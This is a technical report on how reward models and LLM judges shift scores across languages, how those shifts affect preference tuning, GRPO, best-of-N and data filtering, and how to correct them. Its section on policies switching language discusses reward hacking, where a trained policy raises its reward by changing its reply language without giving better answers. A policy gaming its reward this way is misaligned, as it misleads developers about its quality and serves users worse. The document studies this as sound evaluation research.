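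Research on features other than language shows that a modest imbalance in the training data can produce a stronger bias in the model. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled tests, models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases. But the two responses in a pair are usually in the same language, so a language imbalance would have to lie in how many pairs each language has, or in what kinds of mistakes its rejected responses contain.

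M-Prometheus was trained on multilingual data, but its grades still varied by language, so such training may not solve the problem. It graded English generously, while most of the other evaluators were strict with English. A different mix of training languages may therefore change which languages benefit without making the scores equal. The evaluators also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training data.

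*CroCo* varied the languages in preference data while keeping the rest of the method fixed, although it trained a policy and not a reward model. In its mixed-language pairs, the prompt was normally in the language of the chosen response. The researchers also tried putting the prompt in the language of the rejected response, so that the chosen response never matched the prompt's language. This made the policy worse in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. The result shows that the arrangement of languages in preference pairs affects what a model learns from them. No comparable experiment has yet tested how this arrangement affects a reward model's raw scores.

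### Translation artefacts

A preference for translationese could raise the scores of responses in every other language relative to the untranslated English ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of this preference in LLM judges by comparing each human-written text with its back-translated version. For both versions, they measured how close the judge's internal representation of the text was to its typical representation of English, and how predictable the text was, per token, to a model that had already seen the English version.

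Judges chose the machine version more often when it was closer to English and when it was more predictable. Machine translation tends to follow the source closely, so it would have both traits. The researchers suspect that English-heavy pre-training and later training on translated text cause the bias, but they say it is difficult to trace to particular data because developers disclose so little about their training.

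This finding also limits the uncertainty hypothesis. If translations score higher because they are predictable, then they gain from resembling English rather than from being unfamiliar to the model. Both effects could still occur together, with resemblance to English affecting scores between two versions in the same language and unfamiliarity affecting scores between languages.

Outright translation errors probably explain less of the shift. Kumar found that a sentence pair's stereotype score in English correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Restricting the comparison to faithful translations raised the second correlation only to 0.27. These scores measure stereotyping in language models, not reward, but they show that changing the language can reorder scores in ways that neither rewording nor mistranslation explains.

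### An experiment to separate the causes

The causes make different predictions about good responses and about text with extra tokens:

| Cause | Good responses outside English | Bad responses outside English | Same text cut into more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient when uncertain | Higher | Higher | Higher only if uncertainty rises |
| Weaker comprehension | Lower | Higher | Little change if still readable |
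| Preference for more tokens | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Faults and merits learned mainly in English | Lower | Higher | Little change |
| Preference for translated text | Higher | Higher | No change |

Scoring the chosen responses is the easiest first step and would show which group of causes dominates. Researchers can also use the existing data to test the effect of token count better than by correlating 23 averages. For each response, they can calculate how many tokens translation into Hindi added and how much the score changed. If token count affects scores, the responses that gained the most tokens should have the largest score shifts. Comparing each response with its own translation largely removes differences in content.

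A decisive experiment has to change one cause at a time, which requires training models. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) shows how to do this for token count. It trained small language models with the same architecture on Nepali and English, using either a faulty tokeniser or a repaired one that fitted about three times as much text into the same number of tokens. An extra run trained the model with the faulty tokeniser on as much text as the other model, to rule out the amount of training text as the cause of any difference.

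A researcher could take the two language models trained on the same amount of text and build two reward models from each, one using only English preference pairs and the other using the same number of pairs split equally between English and Nepali. All four would then score the same good and bad responses, including some written by Nepali speakers and translated into English. A score shift that appears only with the faulty tokeniser would point to token count or to uncertainty that the tokeniser causes. A shift that disappears with balanced pairs would point to the preference data. If the shift reverses when the Nepali text is the original, translation is responsible.

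If any remaining shift lowers the scores of good responses and raises those of bad ones, the most likely explanation would be weaker comprehension. If it raises both, the most likely explanation would be that the model is lenient when uncertain. Measuring uncertainty as the total bits for each parallel response would keep the two tokenisers comparable. Dividing that total by the number of bytes would also do this, but it would skew comparisons between scripts, because a Nepali character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. The models in the template have only 268 million parameters, so the result would need to be confirmed on reward models of the size developers use.

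## What a language shift does to training and filtering

If a reward model adds 3 points to every Hindi score, the effect on the policy it trains depends on which scores the system compares. The offset cancels only among responses in the same language. If the system compares Hindi responses with English ones, the offset may reward the policy for answering English questions in Hindi.

### An offset cancels when the prompt fixes the language

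For one prompt x, the usual reinforcement learning objective, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model (the reference), is

J = Σ policy(y|x) × r(x, y) − β × Σ policy(y|x) × log[policy(y|x) / reference(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

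To find the policy that maximises J, define

optimum(y|x) = reference(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log[optimum(y|x) / reference(y|x)] + β × log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

J = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(policy, optimum).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals the optimum. The target of training is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

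Adding a constant C to the score of every response to a prompt x multiplies each exp(r/β) by exp(C/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the optimal policy stays the same. If users who write in Hindi always get replies in Hindi, a Hindi offset is such a constant and has no effect on the trained policy.

DPO, the pairwise tuning method that *CroCo* credits to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, compares two responses to the same prompt. The term β × log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and DPO can use β × log(policy/reference) as an implicit reward. *CroCo* argues from this that preference tuning needs only a consistent ranking within each language, even if scores are miscalibrated between languages.

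In *CroCo*, the policy writes 64 responses to each prompt in each language, and a Skywork reward model scores them. The chosen response has the highest score, and the rejected response has the score closest to two standard deviations below the mean. Adding a constant to all 64 scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves both choices unchanged because the mean and standard deviation change accordingly. DPO then trains on the pairs without using the scores, so neither an offset nor uniform compression within one language can affect the result.

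The results of *CroCo* fit this argument. The tuned version of EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual language model, beat the original on structured tasks in 10 of 14 settings. The settings covered seven languages, each with training on that language alone or on all seven. On open-ended prompts, a Qwen judge preferred the version tuned on all seven languages in 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language. Separate runs in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh also improved on the original, although the reward model's preference data were all in English. These results support the argument only indirectly, because *CroCo* used a single reward model and did not vary its offsets.

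### Best-of-N and group-relative training

Best-of-N sampling selects the response with the highest score, so a change that preserves the order of scores doesn't affect the selection. When all N responses are in the same language, offsets and compression preserve that order, but item-by-language interactions can still change which response is selected.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, interactions make up 18.8% of the variance that remains after removing language averages. Suppose the same share applies to 16 responses to one prompt, with normally distributed scores. The highest-scoring response would then be 1.59 standard deviations above average on the part of the score that all languages share, compared with 1.77 without interactions. The real loss could be larger than this rough estimate, because 16 responses to one prompt probably differ less in quality than 100 different benchmark items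 do.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, also compares responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of them and turns each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. Zhang and colleagues, the CARB team, give the formula

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + η),

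where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In this invented example, the Hindi scores have an offset of 3 and a slope of 0.5:

| Response | English score | Hindi score | Advantage in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | −2 | 2 | −1.34 |

Subtracting the group mean removes the offset, and dividing by the group's spread removes the slope.

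The group has to consist of responses to one prompt. Suppose a developer instead subtracts 2.25, the average score of a batch that contains all eight responses. Three of the four Hindi responses are then above average, and the worst is only 0.25 points below. Over many samples this error averages out, because a policy cannot make every response to a prompt more likely at once. In a single update, though, training would reinforce whichever Hindi responses happened to be in the batch, including mediocre ones, so the offset would make training noisier without changing its objective.

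### Compression weakens training in a language

Not every method divides by the group's spread. Without that step, a slope s turns the optimum into

reference(y|x) × exp(s × quality/β) = reference(y|x) × exp(quality / (β/s)),

leaving out the rescaling. A slope of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling β.

For example, suppose a good response scores 3 and a bad one −1 in English, but 2 and 0 in a language with compressed scores. If the reference policy produces each response half the time and β is 2 in both languages, the trained policy produces the good response 88% of the time in English but only 73% in the other language.

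The two rough estimates of Hindi's slope from Zhou and colleagues' data, 0.79 and 0.64, would have the same effect as raising β by 27% and 56%. A developer who knows the slope could partly compensate by using a smaller β for Hindi prompts.

Weaker training can be appropriate. If a reward model gives smaller gaps in Hindi because it is less able to tell good responses from bad ones there, it makes sense for the policy to rely on it less. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which removes this effect. Four Hindi responses with nearly equal scores get advantages as large as four English ones whose scores clearly differ, even if the Hindi differences are mostly noise. Normalisation therefore helps when the Hindi ranking is reliable and only the scale is narrower, but it can do harm when the narrow scale reflects real uncertainty.

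### When the policy can choose its language

The offset stops cancelling once a policy can answer the same prompt in more than one language. Suppose that every response has a counterpart in a second language that says the same thing and scores d points higher. By the formula for the optimum,

trained odds of switching = reference odds of switching × exp(d/β).

Suppose that the reference replies in the second language 0.1% of the time, d is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The odds start at about 0.001 and increase by a factor of exp(5), or 148. The trained policy would therefore reply in the second language about 13% of the time. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

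| Score advantage d | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.73% | 96% | over 99.9% |

These figures describe the result of training to the optimum. At the start, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses would contain a reply in the second language, so the scoring advantage of such replies would rarely affect the policy. A short training run might end before they become common.

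With GRPO, d has to be measured in standard deviations of the group's scores. If the standard deviation is 2, an advantage of 0.5 points counts as 0.25. The formula is then only approximate, because the mean and standard deviation change as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their GRPO runs, so even an advantage of this size might matter.

The value of d depends on more than the offset. A reply in the wrong language usually loses points for the mismatch, so switching raises the score only if the offset exceeds that penalty. The policy may also write worse answers in the second language. Switching is more likely to raise the score when the prompt leaves the language open, as a request for code or a list of names might.

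With compression, which language scores higher depends on how good the responses are. In the example with scores of 3 and −1 in English and 2 and 0 in the compressed language, a policy that can only write bad responses gains a point by switching from English, while one that can write good responses loses a point. Since training favours the highest-scoring responses, a capable policy would end up writing in English, even though bad responses score higher in the other language.

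Zhou and colleagues' raw scores are all for rejected responses. The higher scores for bad Hindi responses suggest that a weak policy would have an incentive to switch to Hindi. They are weak evidence about a strong policy, which would respond to the scores of good answers. If good answers score lower in low-resource languages, as Son and colleagues found on their reading tests, a strong policy would have an incentive to switch to a high-resource language.

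### Evidence that policies switch language

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models "may learn to gain higher rewards simply by shifting languages". This would be reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. They base this conjecture on their scoring results and did not train a policy to test it.

*CroCo* provides some related evidence about policies exploiting a reward model. In one comparison on Danish tasks, tuning on a fixed set of pairs raised performance by about 0.6 points. When the policy instead generated new responses for the reward model to score throughout training, performance stayed within 0.2 points of the original. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy amplifies the reward model's biases, but describes the result as only suggestive. It also measured task performance, not the language of the replies.

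A direct test would record the language of each reply throughout training. To show that the reward model caused a change, researchers could repeat the run with different constants added to its scores in one language. If replies in that language become more common as the constant grows, the scores are causing the change. In a control run where every reply must be in the prompt's language, the constant should make no difference.

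Such evidence has to come from a learned reward. Policies can also drift under a correctness reward, where a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the language. The cause would then be the policy's own ability. Suppose that a policy solves a problem 60% of the time when it works in English and 50% of the time in Hindi. Averaging the weights exp(r/β) over right and wrong answers gives

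change in the odds of English = (0.4 + 0.6 × exp(1/β)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × exp(1/β)).

With β = 0.1, this is almost exactly 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The odds of using English rise by only 20%, because correct Hindi answers receive the same reward as correct English ones. If a learned reward instead gave every English response an extra 0.1 points, the odds would be multiplied by exp(1), or about 2.7, whether or not English helped the policy solve the problem.

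A correctness reward can still cause a large language shift on problems that the policy can solve in only one language, because switching to that language improves the answer, although the user may be unable to read it. Language mixing in a reasoning model after training on mathematics is therefore not evidence that an evaluator favours any of those languages.

### Selecting data from a multilingual pool

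If a developer using rejection sampling ranks the responses to each prompt separately, the offset cancels, as it does in best-of-N. If the developer instead ranks responses in all languages together, languages with higher scores will supply more of the data.

A fixed score offset between languages distorts the language mix more as selection gets stricter. For example, suppose half of a pool is English and half is Hindi, with equal quality. Scores in both languages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, but the Hindi scores are 2 points higher on average. Hindi would then make up 67% of the top 10% of the pool and about 75% of the top 1%.

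The selected Hindi responses would also be worse on average, because a Hindi response could be selected at a lower level of quality. A policy trained on them would get more Hindi data than the developer intended, and weaker examples of it.

*CroCo* pooled responses from seven languages and found no such imbalance in its pairs. Average scores for EuroLLM-9B's responses differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of language, because the 6 points include differences between prompts, and only the spread among responses to the same prompt matters when a developer chooses between them. All seven languages were Western European, so a pool that included Greek or Hindi could be less balanced.

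Chen and colleagues filtered web pages for pretraining by keeping the top-scoring 10% in each language. A scorer that consistently rated some languages higher than others therefore could not change how much Thai or Turkish text went into the training data. The filter reduced 3 trillion tokens in 17 languages to roughly 300 billion, and they added the 200 billion highest-scoring tokens from a separate English collection of 1.5 trillion.

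Quotas also have a drawback. If 20% of the available pages in one language are good and only 5% in another, taking 10% of each discards good text in the first and keeps poor text in the second. A single ranking would handle this better if scores were comparable across languages.

### One threshold for 23 languages

To see how score shifts affect filtering, Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for each evaluator and category at the median score over all languages. They set it on one part of the data and applied it to the rest. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest acceptance rates among the 23 languages:

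| Category | Four reward models | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | – | – |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 14.0 | 29.7 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | – | – |
| Safety | 36.9 | 19.6 | 32.7 |

GPT-4.1-mini's gap on Chat-Hard is barely above the roughly 12 points expected by chance, but most of the other gaps are well above it. The reward models' gap is smallest on reasoning items, which fits the smaller score shifts in that category.

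The paper describes 43 points as the largest gap, but that figure is probably an average over the four reward models. On safety items, Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, a 44-point gap. It correctly ranked 93% of the English safety pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. Even among languages with more than 95% accuracy, acceptance rates in the study differed by up to 34 points.

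All these responses are rejected ones, so the Ukrainian filter lets through many more bad responses. Not all of them are dangerous, since some safety items test for excessive caution and the bad response can be a refusal of a harmless request. The study does not report acceptance rates for chosen responses, which would show how many good English responses the same threshold removes.

The free-speech question is a less certain example. Its rejected response scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, but the median threshold may not lie between those scores. In another experiment on the safety items, Zhou and colleagues report that the same reward model had median scores of −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. If those medians applied here, a threshold near them would keep both versions of the response. The two analyses may have used different items or formats, but the example is better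 evidence of a large score shift than of how the median threshold would filter the response.

The Hindi median is 8.6 points higher than the English one, so a threshold that accepted half of the English responses would accept far more than half of the Hindi ones. Setting a separate threshold for each language removes much of this difference in acceptance rates but requires the system to identify the language correctly.

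### A toxicity filter that was stricter in German

In an earlier case, from content moderation, the filter was too strict in one language instead of too lenient. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) tested Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely a comment is to seem toxic. Its scores range from 0 to 1, and websites can hide or remove comments that score above a threshold, just as developers can filter responses by their reward model scores.

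The researchers translated a sample of 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The German tweets scored higher than their translations by a median of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a website would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Across the thresholds they tried, the median increase in removals was about 430%, or more than five times as many.

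A small shift can have such a large effect because few tweets score near the threshold. Most English translations scored close to 0, so even a modest rise in German scores could multiply the number of tweets scoring at the top of the scale.

Language is a much better explanation for the lower English scores than machine translation softening the insults. Italian tweets scored almost the same as their English translations, so translation did not lower scores in general. When the researchers translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher, even though they were also translations.

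Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English. The two versions of an article are not translations of each other, but neither is likely to contain much abuse, so the result suggests that the problem was not limited to Twitter.

The cause was probably specific to this model. A few exact scores accounted for more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which did not happen elsewhere. Nogara and colleagues found no words or special characters that explained these spikes. German has plenty of training text, so a general shortage of data is an unlikely cause. The tests date from 2022 and 2023, and the service may have changed since.

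Nogara and colleagues also report that the difference between the German and English scores grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9, and conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. But much of that correlation comes from how the difference is calculated. It is the German score minus the English score, and most English scores were near 0, so the difference will usually be large when the German score is large. Grouping the tweets by human toxicity ratings would be a fairer test of whether the difference grows with toxicity.

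Perspective API learned from absolute labels on individual comments, which constrain raw scores directly. The German result shows that training a filter on such labels does not guarantee comparable scores across languages.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy because training a policy with every candidate would be expensive. Two teams tested whether multilingual benchmarks predict the results of policy training, and both found that M-RewardBench was a poor predictor.

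Zhang and colleagues first tested best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models. Several policies generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected one. The prompts came from three multilingual tests of regional and cultural knowledge. The researchers scored the multiple-choice test automatically and used GPT-4o to grade the open-ended answers. They then ranked the reward models by the quality of the answers they selected. This ranking agreed closely with the models' ranking on the CARB benchmark, but only weakly with their ranking on the M-RewardBench benchmark.

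They also used GRPO to train policies based on Llama 3.1 8B with 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%, which was not statistically significant. With only 17 reward models, a benchmark would need to explain about 23% to reach significance, so M-RewardBench could still have some predictive value.

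CARB had an advantage in this comparison because it tests the same kind of cultural knowledge as the final tasks. M-RewardBench might better predict how well a policy writes code in Portuguese. The result supports choosing a benchmark that resembles the intended use, but it does not show that CARB is a better predictor in general.

Son and colleagues ran a similar test on a very different task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote 32 solutions to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems, and five reward models each picked the one they rated best. MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in how well the reward models did (p = 0.027). RewardBench and M-RewardBench scores explained almost none.

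Five reward models are too few for a precise estimate. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of variation that MM-Eval explains runs from about 4% to 99%. Any benchmark would have to explain at least 77% to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderately useful one. Son and colleagues sensibly used only models of 7 to 13 billion parameters so that size would not dominate the comparison, but this left them with few models.

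Neither team tested whether consistent raw scores lead to better policies. Both related final results to accuracy on a benchmark, which offsets cannot change. Both also used the reward models in ways that would hide most offsets, since best-of-N and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt. M-RewardBench's poor predictions are therefore more likely due to its choice of tasks or the small number of reward models than to its failure to detect offsets. A study of the harm offsets cause would need a step where they matter, such as pooled data selection or a shared threshold.

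## Correcting a shift and reporting the test

Many score shifts need no correction. Whether a shift needs correcting depends on how the developer uses the scores, and the right correction depends on whether the shift is an offset, compression or an interaction.

### Deciding whether and how to correct

A developer can decide in three steps:

1. Check whether any use compares scores across languages. A shared threshold does, and so does a ranking that pools languages or a policy that can choose its language. Best-of-N sampling within one language does not, and neither does preference tuning as in *CroCo*. If no use does, offsets are harmless and the developer can concentrate on verdicts and gaps.
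2. Find out what kind of shift it is by comparing parallel content, with chosen and rejected responses apart. Mistranslations and differences that the designers endorse should come out first.
3. Apply the remedy that fits.

| Average shift from English to Hindi | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen +2, rejected +2 | Offset | Subtract 2 from every Hindi score |
| Chosen −2, rejected +2 | Compression | Stretch the Hindi scores around their midpoint |
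| Both 0, but single responses move by several points | Interaction | Retrain or replace the evaluator |

Real results usually have a mix of these causes. Shifts in the scores of individual responses count as interaction only to the extent that they exceed the score differences between two translations into the same language.

### Subtracting an average for each language

Zhou and colleagues tested the simplest correction on four reward models and four benchmark categories, which makes 16 runs. In each run they calculated

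offset(L) = average score in language L − average score over all languages,

and subtracted it from every score in that language. A response then passes a threshold T if

score − offset(L) > T, which is the same as score > T + offset(L).

Subtracting the average is therefore the same as giving each language its own threshold. If Hindi has an offset of 2 and the common threshold is 1, a Hindi response needs a raw score above 3.

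The correction reduced the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates among the 23 languages from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points on average:

| Category | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The paper reports a 60.9% improvement, which is the mean of the 16 runs' individual reductions. Calculating the reduction from the two averages in the last row gives 65%.

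The smaller acceptance-rate gap is the main finding from Zhou and colleagues' test. They also report that the correction removed 100% of the variance between language averages in every run, and they take this as confirmation that one offset per language captures the differences perfectly. But subtracting each language's own average always makes the averages equal, even if the scores are random numbers, so the 100% figure isn't evidence for their claim.

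The remaining 11.6-point gap is weak evidence of further bias, because with 100 responses per language, even a perfect correction would leave a gap of about 10 points by chance. The same assumptions gave about 12 points for uncorrected scores. The figure is lower here because the offsets are estimated from the same responses that the test uses, so they also absorb some sampling error. Zhou and colleagues' corrected scores are better evidence of further bias, because they still differ between languages in two ways.

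First, scores are more spread out in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, than in Persian, with 4.69. This has little effect when the threshold is near each language's average, because about half of the responses pass in both languages. But if scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 10 points above the average, 4.6% of English responses would pass and only 1.7% of Persian ones. A developer can equalise acceptance rates at any single cut-off by setting each language's threshold at the same percentile, although Zhou and colleagues write that moving a threshold cannot do this for distributions of different shapes. In this case the Persian threshold would be 7.9 points above the average instead of 10, but other cut-offs would need a different offset.

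Second, 18.8% of the variance in the corrected scores is item-by-language interaction. Some responses score higher after translation and others score lower, so any constant that reduces the gap for one group widens it for the other.

Separate thresholds also depend on language identification, which makes errors on text that mixes languages, so a system may apply the wrong threshold.

### What rescaling adds and what it cannot repair

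Rescaling corrects the spread as well as the average. In this invented example, languages D and E both have an average of 3 and half the spread of English:

| Response | English | D, raw | D, average subtracted | D, rescaled | E, raw | E, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Third | −2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | −6 | 0 | −3 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

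With a threshold of 4, only the first response passes in English. After subtracting the average, no response in D scores above 4. Doubling the resulting scores restores the English scores exactly, so the first response passes again.

In E the evaluator ranks the second and third responses in the wrong order. With a threshold of 0, half of the responses pass in English and half pass in E after rescaling. But in E the third response passes and the second does not, so equal acceptance rates do not show that the right responses pass.

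Matching standard deviations can miss compression, because interaction and noise widen the spread too. It is safer to match the average chosen and rejected scores directly:

corrected score = English midpoint + (English gap / gap in L) × (score − midpoint in L).

The midpoint is halfway between the average chosen and rejected scores, and the gap is the difference between them. If Hindi has a midpoint of 3.25 and a gap of 6.5, and English has a midpoint of 2 and a gap of 8, a raw Hindi score of 6.5 is 3.25 above its midpoint. Multiplying that distance by the ratio of the gaps (8 / 6.5 ≈ 1.23) and adding the English midpoint gives a corrected score of 2 + 1.23 × 3.25 ≈ 6.

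Rescaling a language's scores doesn't change their order within that language. URM picked the better Hebrew chat response only 56% of the time, and it would still do so after any rescaling. This weakness also limits a filter. Suppose good and bad responses differ by 2 standard deviations in English but by only 1 in Hebrew. A threshold halfway between them in English accepts 84% of the good responses and 16% of the bad ones. In Hebrew, the developer can hold bad responses to 16% and lose half of the good ones, or keep 84% of the good ones and let through half of the bad. The better choice depends on the use, and a safety filter would normally need the first.

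### Estimate the correction on parallel content

The averages used to estimate the offset have to come from parallel content. Suppose a policy writes worse in Hindi than in English, by 1 point on average, and the reward model adds 2 points to everything in Hindi. The policy's Hindi answers will then score 1 point higher on average than its English ones. A developer who equalises the two averages will subtract 1 point instead of 2. Hindi answers will still score 1 point higher than equally good English ones, and the equal averages will hide the policy's weakness in Hindi. If the reward model had no offset, the same procedure would add 1 point to every Hindi answer and remove a real difference in quality from the scores.

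Once the developer has estimated an offset on parallel content, it can be applied to other text. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* does this for a reward based on similarity to a reference answer. Before training, the method measures the average similarity of texts that mean the same thing, separately for each pair of languages. During training it uses

corrected similarity = raw similarity − λ × (average for this language pair − average over all pairs),

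where λ sets the strength of the correction. If equivalent Korean and English texts have an average similarity of 0.80 and the overall average is 0.88, a λ of 1 adds 0.08 to a Korean response compared with an English reference. A second version replaces each similarity with its percentile among scores for the same language pair. Those scores include texts that do not match, so this version can correct the spread too. Either way, ten languages require estimates for 45 pairs of different languages.

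In Zhou and colleagues' data, an offset between two languages estimated from 100 parallel responses has a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points, and 1,000 responses would narrow it to about ±0.2. An offset also applies only to the kind of content it was estimated from. The reward models' shift from English to Greek was about three times as large on safety items as on reasoning items, so a single Greek offset would be wrong for both.

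Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human labels but requires several evaluators to score the same items. For each evaluator and language it calculates

correction = average in this cell − evaluator's average − language's average + overall average,

and subtracts the result. If one evaluator scores Hindi 3 points above English and another only 1 point above, both end up 2 points above. The method removes the disagreement between evaluators and leaves the 2 points they share. Removing those requires an outside anchor, such as human ratings.

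On M-RewardBench items in seven languages, the correction raised a five-evaluator panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. Subtracting the same constant from both responses' scores cannot change which is higher, so this gain is not evidence that the method corrects ordinary pairwise verdicts. Mahmood and colleagues also warn that the correction may remove real differences in ability, for example if one evaluator judges Arabic better than the others.

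### Translating everything into English

If the evaluator scores only English text, its scores can't vary with the language of the text. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) takes this approach. Language models answered moral questions in five other languages, a program translated the answers back into English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. Two other models checked samples of the translations for changes in meaning.

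With this method, however, translation errors affect the score, and politeness or rhyme in the original may be lost before the evaluator can judge them. A judge that prefers machine-translated text, as Zhang and colleagues found in their study of translationese, might also favour the translated answers over ones first written in English. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) avoids this by using translation only while preparing a checklist of criteria. The judge then reads the original prompt and response.

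Chen and colleagues tested a related choice for their scorer of web documents. They trained one version on multilingual documents that they had translated into English and labelled in translation. They trained the other on English documents whose labels they carried over to translations. Language models pretrained on the documents each version selected averaged 50.02 on multilingual benchmarks for the first version and 50.96 for the second. The difference is small and the two versions learned from different texts, so this is only mild evidence against translating into English first.

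### Voting and revising

A judge can grade an item in several languages and take a majority vote. *When Languages Disagree* tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B. Voting lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0% on XCOPA, a test of causal reasoning, and from 67.0% to 50.4% on Wino-X, a test of what pronouns refer to. It raised accuracy by about 1 point on three other benchmarks. Voting helps only if the judge is right in most of the languages, and it multiplies the number of judgments by the number of languages.

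Another remedy is to have several models vote. Fu and Liu took the majority verdict of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B and measured how consistent it was across languages. On question answering, Fleiss' kappa was 0.32, against 0.07 for the least consistent of the three models. They report all their gains against the least consistent model, presenting the vote as protection for someone who might have picked it. Compared with the most consistent single model, the vote was more consistent on only two of five tasks when the verdicts were correct or incorrect, and on none when they were grades from 1 to 5. Voting also requires three judgments per item, so a developer who can test the models first may do as well with one.

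*When Languages Disagree* (June 2026) proposes using disagreement between languages to revise a judge's verdicts instead of taking a majority vote. The judge translates an item into several languages and gives a verdict with reasons for each version. If the verdicts differ, it reads all the verdicts and reasons and decides again, for up to three rounds. On Wino-X, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.9% and kappa from 0.22 to 0.39. Further rounds raised consistency but not accuracy, which suggests that the judge was settling on the same wrong answers across languages. The method needs translations and repeated judgments for every item. It also relies on written reasons, so it does not work for a reward model that returns only a number.

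### Changing the training data

Since training on same-language pairs leaves the offset free, the most direct remedy is to add pairs that constrain it. Chen and colleagues trained their document scorer, MuRater, on two such kinds. One consists of different documents in different languages, with the preference carried over from the English originals. The other consists of one document in two languages, with a label of 0.5, meaning that neither version is better. For a score difference d between the two versions, the loss is

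−log σ(d) − log σ(−d).

The loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the scores are equal and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2 points, so any offset between the two languages raises it.

On 10,000 parallel documents, the scorer trained with these pairs had a lower mean squared error between languages, and slopes closer to 1, than one trained without them. Both kinds of pair were added at once, so the comparison does not show which helped more. The translations for the training data cost $18,720. The label of 0.5 marks a translation as exactly as good as its source, even when the translation is clumsy, so bad translations would train the scorer to ignore bad writing.

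Reward models could use the same loss, provided that the prompt in each pair is translated along with the response. Otherwise, the models would learn not to penalize replies in the wrong language.

An older approach was to train only on English and rely on the underlying language model to carry the learning over to other languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) built reward models from two language models with 3 billion parameters. They trained some on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. The English-trained models were about 4 points more accurate than the others on average in those four languages, although the comparison partly reflects the quality of the translated training data. In Chinese, however, the English-trained models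 lost 14 and 11 points on chat items.

The accuracy figures and the win rates of policies the team tuned with these reward models depend only on comparisons within one language, so they cannot show whether raw scores were comparable across languages. English training also did not settle whether reward models are as accurate in other languages. A year later, *mR3* (2025), a paper on training multilingual evaluators, still described existing reward models as weaker outside English.

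### What a test report should state

A reader needs enough information to tell a language effect from a translation effect, and to judge whether it matters for a particular use. The report should state:

- who or what translated the material, who checked it, and how much scores differed between two translations
- which parts changed language: the prompt, the response or a judge's instructions
- for chosen and rejected responses separately, the average paired shift with a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the shifts, and the acceptance rates at the threshold that the system will use
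- the new errors and corrections among the verdicts
- which differences the designers endorse, and what the tester did with those items.

Suppose a developer keeps answers with a reward above 0 as training data and wants to extend the filter from English to Hindi.

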